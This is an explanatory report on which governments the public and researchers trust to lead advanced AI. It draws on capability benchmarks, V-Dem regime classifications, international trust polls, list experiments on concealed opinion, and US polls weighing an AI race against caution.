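# How citizens and researchers judge which governments should lead advanced AI

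## What does it mean for a government to lead in AI, and how are governments classified?

Many governments, AI companies and researchers hold that democracies should lead in advanced AI because they would handle it more safely than autocracies. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their successors. In February 2025 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, issued the *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* in its chief executive's name. The statement listed the need for democracies to keep the lead among the topics that deserved more urgency. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), relying on an unnamed source who had spoken to CNBC, reported that Amodei told leaders at the June 2026 G7 summit that cooperation on AI should cover access to the best models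 and trade in chips, and should exclude China.

The claim rests on democratic checks, which are the courts, legislatures, free press, elections and independent agencies that can expose, block or reverse a democratic government's decisions. On this view, a government that faces these checks should make fewer dangerous mistakes with AI and find it harder to turn AI against its own people. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until "lead", "democracy" and "safely" have fixed meanings.

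### Three questions about leadership

Leading in AI can mean being ahead in capability or setting the rules that others follow. Arguments about leadership tend to mix three questions: who has the best systems, whom people trust to make the rules, and whose victory would be safer.

Benchmarks can largely settle who has the best systems. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. People can argue about whether Moonshot chose its benchmarks well without holding any opinion of the Chinese government.

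A country that leads in AI isn't necessarily trusted to make the rules, and it can lose trust by using its lead. In 2026 the United States restricted access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and several allied governments warned that this could weaken cooperation among democracies, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit*. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wants to tie rule-making to capability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Under that plan, others would follow American rules partly because they need American models, so their compliance wouldn't necessarily mean they trust the United States.

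No benchmark or poll can directly answer whose victory in AI would be safer, because the question is about the future. The question also assumes that there is something to win. Race framing, the habit of describing AI policy as a contest between countries that one of them must win, makes the same assumption. For example, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a US government body, opens with the US and China "locked in a contest over artificial intelligence". Some of the people closest to the work are uneasy about speed itself. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, so presumably they do not think that being ahead is enough (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

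### Who is ahead in late 2026

Companies based in the United States are ahead in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

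Estimates of the present gap vary a good deal:

- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report on Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI also finds a four-month lag since January 2026 for the best open-weight models of any country.
- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put it at around 3% in October.
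- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. He cited export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. That was about 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then two weeks old, and level with the score that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached eight months earlier, at the end of March. The percentage makes the gap sound trivial because the index has no natural zero. Months are a better unit for judging how long a lead lasts, though they are rough too. Epoch's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141 to 147. By Epoch's count, the top score has risen by 14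 points a year since September 2024, so that range spans about five months of progress. Estimates of four months and seven months may therefore not really disagree.

The two sides differ more clearly in computing power. Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the gap was wider still for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The two governments may also have different goals. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, science and government services, not to build "artificial general intelligence".

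The European Union matters mainly as a rule-maker. Its AI Act binds companies from anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU market. The EU's best-known developer, the French company Mistral AI, released a model in May 2025 that scored 12 points below OpenAI's best on Epoch's index.

Companies own these AI systems. When people say that the United States leads in AI, they mean that firms based there do. The government exerts control over the technology through law, export controls, contracts and pressure.

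### How political scientists classify governments

Regime type is the kind of political system a country has, placed on a scale from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. In an autocracy, people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. A liberal democracy has free elections, along with courts, a legislature, a press and civil liberties that limit the government between elections. "Liberal" refers to those limits, not to left-wing or right-wing politics.

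V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, produces a widely used set of scores. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to it, and it covers 202 countries and territories as far back as 1789 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026).

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as whether a particular national election was free and fair, rather than how democratic a country is. The election question is scored from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 4, with a written description of each step. Usually five to ten experts answer each question for each country and year. A statistical model then combines their answers. It gives less weight to experts who repeatedly disagree with the others, adjusts for those who mark harshly or leniently, and attaches an uncertainty range to each result.

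V-Dem uses the combined answers to build larger indices. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: the share of citizens with the right to vote, whether voters choose the officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. V-Dem combines these in two ways and averages the results. The first method multiplies them, so a country with almost no freedom of association scores near zero even if all its citizens can vote. The second adds them, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines this electoral score with a measure of checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties.

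For many purposes a category is handier than a decimal. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, used V-Dem's data to sort countries into four:

| Category | What defines it | Countries in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
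| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, or too little freedom of expression and association | 57 | India, Russia, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

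Nord and colleagues mark countries whose uncertainty range crosses a boundary between categories. They count 87 democracies, but the number could be as low as 74 or as high as 95. The United States dropped out of the top category, "liberal democracy", in the 2026 report but could still belong there. Britain and Canada are also below the line but could belong in the top category, while France and Italy are in it but could belong in the one below. Five of the G7's seven members, all but Germany and Japan, are therefore borderline cases.

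The main criticism of V-Dem concerns how it measures change over time, which matters for judging democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic checks by an elected government. In 2024 Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need little judgement and found scant evidence of global decline over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were evading term limits no more often. Little and Meng suggested that leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that these indicators miss, or that alarming news coverage may have made the experts more pessimistic. They thought pessimism explained at least some of the discrepancy between the indicators and the expert ratings, and noted that V-Dem's model assumes each expert's standards stay constant over the years.

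Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that narrow questions leave little room for a general mood to sway experts' ratings, and that V-Dem's model gives less weight to a few unusually gloomy experts. They conceded that the model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. They also objected that Little and Meng mostly measured elections, while today's elected strongmen tend to target courts, the press and civil society.

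*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of their own country. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked a random half about the state of democracy worldwide before asking about their own country. That half rated their own country's trend slightly lower, at 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The same prompt did make them significantly more negative about their country's restaurants. The result is somewhat reassuring for users of V-Dem's data, but the experiment was largely the work of V-Dem's own researchers, only about a fifth of the experts took part, and changing the order of two questions is a weak substitute for ten years of worrying headlines. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Helmke, Rau and colleagues)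 looked for the same bias in 19 waves of surveys about US democracy and found none, though it also could not test the hypothesis directly. Bias seems unlikely to explain the whole reported decline, but a small bias remains possible.

This matters for small changes over a few years, though not for the contrast between the United States and China, which is wide on any measure. It also matters for the safety argument, which depends more on courts, legislatures and the press than on how often ruling parties lose elections. Simple counts measure those institutions poorly, so testing the argument requires some expert judgement.

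### What "safer" could mean

"Democracies would handle AI more safely" could refer to any of four outcomes:

1. Fewer accidents: AI systems do less unintended harm through error, poor testing or careless use.
2. Less loss of control: there is less chance that people end up unable to correct or stop an AI system.
3. Less misuse by outsiders: criminals and rival states get less help from AI with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons.
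4. Less abuse by the government itself: officials make less use of AI to spy on, censor or repress the people they govern.

A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a law requiring AI companies to log what users ask and report anything suspicious would help the government catch someone planning an attack, but it would also let the government see what its critics are asking about. Whether such a law makes a country safer depends largely on who can see the logs and who can punish an official for misusing them.

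Democratic checks bear most directly on government abuse, which they are meant to limit. They also bear on power concentration, in which AI gives a small group, in government or in a company, power that nobody can check. They affect accidents less directly, through courts that can award damages and reporters who can embarrass a careless company. This effect is hard to measure because a country with a free press will record more accidents than one that hides them. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions whatever its regime type, probably matters at least as much as democratic checks for preventing misuse by outsiders. A democracy with an understaffed cyber agency may protect people worse than a competent autocracy.

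The link is weakest for loss of control. Elections and lawsuits take months or years, and people might not have that long to respond to an AI system they can no longer stop. Democratic institutions would help mainly if they had already given someone the authority and technical means to halt a dangerous system.

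## Which governments do people around the world trust with AI?

People disagree widely about which government they trust to regulate AI, and the ranking depends on which countries pollsters survey. Across 25 countries in 2025, the European Union ranked first and China last, but China ranked first in a smaller group of countries in 2026. Pollsters have asked less often who is ahead in the AI race, and they rarely ask whose victory would be safer outside the United States. Some US polls make people choose between speed and safety.

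### The 25 countries of 2025

The widest comparison is *How People Around the World View AI*, by the non-partisan US polling organisation Pew Research Center. It draws on surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and 3,605 Americans in late March. Respondents separately rated how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure, and the first two answers count as trust.

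A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. To find a median across countries, Pew puts the national results in order and takes the middle one. Greece therefore counts for as much as India, and 53% is not the share of the world's people who trust the EU. National results vary enormously, as these eight countries from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) show:

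| Country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71% | 33% | 23% | 70% |
| Greece | 38% | 37% | 34% | 22% |
| United States | 43% | 44% | 13% | 44% |
| Japan | 43% | 41% | 7% | 41% |
| India | 44% | 64% | 27% | 89% |
| Indonesia | 58% | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| Mexico | 35% | 24% | 38% | 50% |
| Nigeria | 72% | 79% | 79% | 46% |

Across the 25 countries, median trust in the EU was 16 points higher than in the United States, while the United States was only 10 points ahead of China. If people judged governments by regime type, the EU and the United States would score about the same, with China well below both. Japanese answers fit that pattern, but Germans rated the United States much closer to China than to the EU. In six countries, more people trusted China than the United States: Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey and,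 by a single point, Italy.

The word "effectively" also makes the answers hard to interpret. Someone might expect China to enforce its AI rules because the Chinese state is strong, but dislike their purpose. That person would be rating state capacity, and might well answer "some trust" without wanting China to lead.

Many respondents also knew little about AI. In India, 35% had heard or read nothing about it, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively, so at least 24% of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI but still trusted their country to regulate it. In Nigeria, at least 11% had heard nothing about AI and trusted China to regulate it. Presumably these people were judging governments in general, so the Nigerian answers are some evidence of China's reputation in Nigeria but hardly any evidence about Chinese AI policy.

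### Why China came first in 2026

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, by Lippert and three Pew colleagues (2026), reports on a survey of 37 countries. Pollsters spoke to more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The same article reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. More people trusted China than the United States or the EU in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

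Press accounts differ on how many places answered the question. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports 12 countries and regions. This count and the other account's seven middle-income countries can both be right if the other five were high-income. Pew may instead have asked only the places missing from its 2025 survey, since exactly 12 of the 37 were, but ten of those 12 are middle-income, not seven. Whichever list is right, all five publics that put China first were absent from the 2025 survey.

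So the two years' medians describe different groups of countries. Re-sorting the 2025 national results shows how much the choice of countries matters:

| Countries | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: all 25 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| 2025: the 16 high-income countries | 54% | 36% | 21.5% |
| 2025: the 9 middle-income countries | 42% | 50% | 39% |
| 2025: the same 9 without Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | 35.5% | 35% | 35% |
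| 2026: 7 middle-income countries | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The first four rows all come from the same interviews, so the differences between them don't reflect changes in opinion. The United States leads comfortably among the nine middle-income countries, but without three African countries its median drops by 15 points, to exactly its 2026 level, and the three powers tie. The figures therefore don't show that trust in China rose from 27% to 43% in a year, or that trust in the United States among middle-income countries fell from 50% to 35%.

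Some real movement towards China is still likely. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next, according to The News International, that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year and had probably influenced the answers about AI. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, found that views of China had improved while views of the United States had worsened, so that most of the countries surveyed now prefer China.

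Asia Times argues that this wider result also depends on the mix of countries. Nearly half of the sample comes from middle-income countries, where China's advantage is greatest. The United States kept its edge in only six countries, including India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. In the Philippines, 81% called the United States a reliable partner and 42% said the same of China, while in Pakistan 84% trusted China and 36% trusted the United States. Not all other pollsters find China gaining. Ruberry (2026), in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*, covered a survey in which confidence in both powers fell.

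Answering the question requires a repeat survey of the same countries. Until then, the safest reading is that China has a strong reputation as an AI regulator in several middle-income Muslim-majority and South Asian countries that earlier polls left out, and a poor one in most rich democracies.

### Who people think is ahead

The London consultancy Public First polled 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report in June 2026. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most respondents now see China as ahead of the United States in AI capability, but that China still trails on trust. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) describes the same split.

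The majority view that China leads in AI capability is wrong by the usual benchmarks, which put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in late June which country was more advanced in AI development, and more chose China than the United States among both women (41% to 7%) and men (31% to 18%). Few people follow benchmarks, so they may be judging by things they can see, such as Chinese electric cars, or by headlines about cheap Chinese models.

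The Public First result seems to conflict with Pew's 2026 medians, in which China was the most trusted of the three, but the two polls appear to have asked about trust in different things. Pew asked about a country's ability to regulate AI, while Public First seems to have asked about Chinese AI systems. A Malaysian could refuse to type anything private into a Chinese chatbot and still believe that the Chinese government keeps its AI companies under firm control. That belief might even be a reason for refusing, if the user worries about the government reading the messages.

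### What goes along with trust

The best predictor of whether people trust a country to regulate AI seems to be whether they like the country. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 57% of people in Turkey with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the Turkish figures were 55% and 21%. In Poland, 61% of those who liked the EU trusted it on AI, against 17% of those who disliked it. The pattern held for China in all 25 countries surveyed and for the United States in every country except the United States itself, where the question makes little sense.

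National averages follow the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) gives the share of people in each country who view China favourably. The correlation between those shares and trust in China on AI a year earlier is about 0.87 across the 25 countries in both surveys (1 would mean that the two rise and fall in perfect step). In Japan, 11% viewed China favourably and 7% had trusted it on AI. In Nigeria, the figures were 78% and 79%. In the five countries where the public put China first on AI in 2026, the share who view it favourably ranges from 56% in Bangladesh to 90% in Pakistan.

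People who like a country don't always trust it on AI, though. In Canada, 44% viewed China favourably in 2026, but only 17% had trusted it on AI the year before. In Poland, the figures were 39% and 13%. Part of each gap may be due to China's image improving between the two surveys, but the rest suggests that some people who are friendly towards China still don't want it writing rules for AI. The argument for democratic leadership depends on people making this kind of distinction.

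Age matters most in views of China. In 19 of the 25 countries, Pew found that adults under 35 trusted China on AI more than those aged 50 and over, and in Spain the gap was 54% to 21%. Some of the gap reflects uncertainty, since older people in several countries were more likely to say they were not sure. If the gap persists as today's young adults age, China's standing will improve even if nobody changes their mind, but surveys from one year can't show whether the gap will persist.

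Politics shapes views of the two Western powers:

- People on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did in 15 countries. In Australia the figures were 53% and 15%.
- Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe trusted the EU less. In Germany, 43% of people who favoured the Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 78% of everyone else.
- In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their own country, against 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. Donald Trump had returned to office two months earlier.

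The American split suggests that many people were rating whoever held power at the time. If so, trust in the United States on AI depends partly on who is in office, and it could fall or recover with an election. Trust in the EU rose with education. In Britain, 67% of people with a postsecondary education trusted the EU on AI, compared with 49% of those with less education.

People who are enthusiastic about AI tend to trust nearly every regulator more. In Greece, 62% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were more concerned than excited. The figures for trust in China were 56% and 32% in Mexico, and those for trust in the United States were 58% and 30% in Brazil. Perhaps people who see little danger in a technology demand less of its regulators, which would help explain why trust is high in some poorer countries.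 GZERO Media (2026) reports that in the Public First poll, Nigeria had the highest net share of people expecting AI to be good for society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

The effect of income is harder to isolate. The medians above show China doing much better in middle-income countries and the EU doing much better in rich ones, but the survey method also differed. Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries and in only one high-income country, Israel. Nearly everyone else answered by phone or online. People may give warmer answers to someone sitting in their home. That could account for some of the gap between rich and poorer countries, but not all of it, because Argentines, Brazilians and Mexicans also answered face to face and weren't very trusting.

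### Trust in one's own government

People tend to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trust the EU, the United States or China. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to do this and 32% did not. Median trust in the EU was slightly lower, and trust in the United States and China was far lower.

The polling company Ipsos asks a similar question about responsible regulation. Its figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, show that Southeast Asians trusted their own governments most, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. According to ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, trust was 81% in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, which was the lowest. The global average was 54%. A newer Ipsos survey of 32 countries (Ipsos,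 2026) concluded that attitudes to AI had not shifted much since a jump between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so the older figures on trust are probably still a fair guide.

The Ipsos and Pew figures nearly match for Indonesia, at 76% and 74%, but differ for the United States, at 31% and 44%. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% of the 5,119 US adults in a later Pew survey distrusted the government to regulate AI, compared with 47% who distrusted "the United States" in 2025. Opinion may have worsened in between. The wording probably matters too, because "the United States" evokes some patriotism, while "the government" brings to mind the president and Congress. Polls that ask about countries, as Pew's international surveys do, may therefore slightly overstate trust in all the governments they cover.

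Singapore and India, both electoral autocracies on V-Dem's scale, have very trusting publics. But Pew's 2025 figures don't neatly fit the idea that autocracies produce trust, or the appearance of it. Germans (70%) and Dutch people (68%) trusted their own country more than Turks did (60%), although V-Dem also counts Turkey as an electoral autocracy. Greece, a democracy, had the lowest figure, at 22%. The highest figures do come from countries where democratic checks are weaker, and there are at least two explanations for that.

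One reason people may trust a government with AI is its performance. Singapore's government has a reputation for competence, and a citizen who has seen it run housing, transport and public health well might reasonably expect it to manage AI well too. But trust in a democracy can be low because its checks on government work. When reporters and opposition politicians publicise failed government computer systems, people learn that their government makes mistakes. A government that hides its failures could earn more trust while doing a worse job. High trust in a survey would then be weak evidence that a government deserves it, even if everyone answers honestly.

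The other explanation is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for giving a safe or expected survey answer instead of the one a person believes. This is mainly a concern for questions about people's own government. A Bangladeshi who tells an interviewer that China would regulate AI badly runs little risk, and less than a Chinese citizen would, so fear is a poor explanation for China's lead in the 2026 medians.

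### Measuring what people won't say

Researchers can estimate how many people hide their views without finding out who they are. The usual method is the list experiment. Suppose 2,000 people take part and a computer randomly splits them into two groups of 1,000.

1. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I drank tea yesterday", "I own a bicycle" and "I took a train this month". Each person reports how many of them are true, but not which ones.
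2. The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth: "I trust my government to regulate AI". These people also report only a number.
3. The first group's answers average 1.4 and the second group's average 2.0.
4. Chance alone decided who went into which group, so the two groups should drink tea, own bicycles and take trains at about the same rates. The extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, which means that about 60% of the second group agreed with it.

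If 85% of people say yes when an interviewer asks them directly, the list result suggests that about 25 percentage points of that support are insincere. Nobody in the second group has revealed their own view, because an answer of "two" doesn't show which two items they counted.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If 70% of people drink tea, 50% own a bicycle and 20% took a train, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin under two points. The method also fails to protect anyone for whom none of the four statements is true, because they have to answer "zero", which reveals distrust. Researchers therefore try to pick statements that make zero rare.

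Careless answers bias list experiments in a subtler way. People who click at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. That difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate towards 50%, whatever people really think. A list experiment can therefore make a government that most people support look less popular than it is.

Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments in China for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The researchers regard even that as an upper bound, since some people may not trust the list either. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of Chinese citizens from protesting against the regime.

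Careless answers probably explain some but not all of the drop. If true support were 90%, half of respondents would have to click at random to lower the estimate to 70%, and three-quarters to lower it to 60%. Earlier list experiments in China, reported in Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), found gaps of about 25 points between direct and indirect answers.

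These gaps are large for list experiments. Blair, Coppock and Moor reviewed decades of them in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) and found that misreporting is usually under ten points, even on sensitive subjects. The correction for China looks unusually large, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from every answer to a sensitive question.

Marcus Tannenberg looked beyond China in *The Autocratic Bias* (2022), using Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys that an independent research network runs in most of Africa. At the end of each interview, people are asked who they think sent the interviewer, and many name the government. Tannenberg compared these people with everyone else in more than 30 countries. In the more autocratic countries, people who thought the government had sent the interviewer reported more trust in the authorities, more approval of them and less corruption.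 In the more democratic ones, this belief made little difference. It also made no systematic difference to answers on harmless topics, which suggests that people were being careful about politics in particular.

This design is weaker than a true experiment because respondents were not randomly assigned to believe that the government sent the interviewer. Those who believe it may differ from other respondents in other ways, such as living where officials visit more often. Still, it is hard to see why such differences would affect political answers in autocracies but not in democracies, unless fear plays some part.

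None of these studies asked about AI, but they allow a rough estimate of how much fear could affect the AI polls. Taking 25 points off Singapore's 81% would leave 56%, close to the global average of 54% and still far above the 31% of Americans. Singapore's gap is probably smaller than 25 points, because Singapore is much less repressive than China. Fear may exaggerate the trust that people in less democratic countries express, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

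### What Chinese people think

Pew's 2025 and 2026 AI surveys didn't cover mainland China, so they show what Nigerians and Germans think of Chinese regulation but not what Chinese people think of it. A small 2023 poll touched on the subject. The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing research group led by Yi Zeng, asked more than 500 people in China about an open letter that had called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. About nine in ten wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, but only about a quarter supported the pause.

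The poll suggests that at least some Chinese people want oversight of AI much as people elsewhere do, which is evidence against the idea that only people in democracies care about it. It can't support much more than that, because the sample was small, came from online volunteers and is now more than three years old. The subject was also fairly safe to discuss, since Chinese officials were talking about AI governance at the time. Respondents weren't asked whether they trusted the Chinese government to write such a framework or obey it, which are the questions they would have had most reason to answer carefully.

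## Do Americans want their country to win an AI race?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but fewer than half call it very important, and most think AI is developing too fast. When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and staying ahead of China, more people usually choose caution. The margin depends on what the question says the country would give up by being cautious, and in one recent poll opinion was split.

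Headlines about the polls differ. The US research institute RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a contest that the country must win, and answered "a resounding yes" in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Two months later, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which voters preferred caution to speed by about four to one. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), written for the polling firm Change Research, reported the firm's finding that most voters would accept stricter rules even if the lead went to China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found lukewarm support for US leadership in AI.

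Three polls followed in September 2026. In the Politico Poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether to risk falling behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported overwhelming support for safety standards. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) presented a poll by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

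| Poll | Sample | Question | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all | Pew Research Center, a non-profit |
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 | RAND, from operating income and donations |
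| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks to the US, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Fox News |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules | Change Research; no client named |
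| Politico Poll (Goddard) | Americans, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI? | Split | Politico |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, results published 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | The Associated Press and NORC |

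### How much leading matters to people

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than they first appear. In RAND's survey, 44.5% of people gave a score of 9 or 10, while 43% of Pew's respondents chose one of its two strongest answers. Similarly, 72% gave RAND a score of 6 or more, and 77% told Pew that leading was at least somewhat important. The match is partly luck, since the scales differ and the surveys were about a year apart. But in both, a little under half of people care a great deal about leading, roughly a quarter care little or not at all, and the rest are in between.

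The RAND and Pew results differ most at the top of the scale. In RAND's survey, 37% gave a 10, labelled "critical to U.S. national interest", while only 22% chose "extremely important" in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). The whole gap may come from people's tendency to jump to the end of a long numerical scale. Enthusiasm may also have faded between the two surveys. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports Public First's finding that the share of Americans expecting AI to make society better fell from 40% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

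RAND overinterpreted its result as agreement with the White House's aim of global dominance in AI. Someone who gives leadership a 6 out of 10 has a mild preference, and even a 10 doesn't show what that person would give up to get it. People can rate any number of goals as very important because rating one highly doesn't require giving up another.

Asking about several goals is more informative, since it at least shows where leadership ranks. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing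 with China, which ranked last of the six goals.

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and the answers were almost identical to those about American leadership, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% giving at least a 6. But the two attitudes seem to have different causes. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China. RAND concluded that many Americans want their country to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, while worry about China reflects a wider rivalry. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the evidence is a correlation, and people who like technology may both use more of it and want their country to be good at it.

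### What people choose when they can't have both

Many Americans want their country both to lead in AI and to go carefully. Across the Pew and AP-NORC polls, 77% think leading is at least somewhat important and 64% think AI is developing too fast, so at least 41% must hold both views if the two samples represent the same public. In a March 2025 Change Research poll of 2,299 registered voters, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

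The trade-off questions are meant to break this tie, and some do it better than others. The Fox News question is a weak test because neither answer says that caution would lose the United States its lead. A voter who expects American companies to stay ahead anyway can choose care without giving anything up. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a public that wants to race. Only 2 in 10 chose speed, so at least half of the 43% who told Pew that leading was extremely or very important would probably have chosen care.

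Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower AI development as a drawback of safety standards, but it didn't mention a rival who would benefit. Support for the standards was 86%. When the same poll offered four views of what AI companies in the United States should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

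Change Research's question is the toughest of those that produced a majority for caution, because it mentions both the downside of caution and the country that would gain. Swartz doesn't give the size of the majority, and 52% would have very different implications for a politician than 75%. He reports that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with China in the question.

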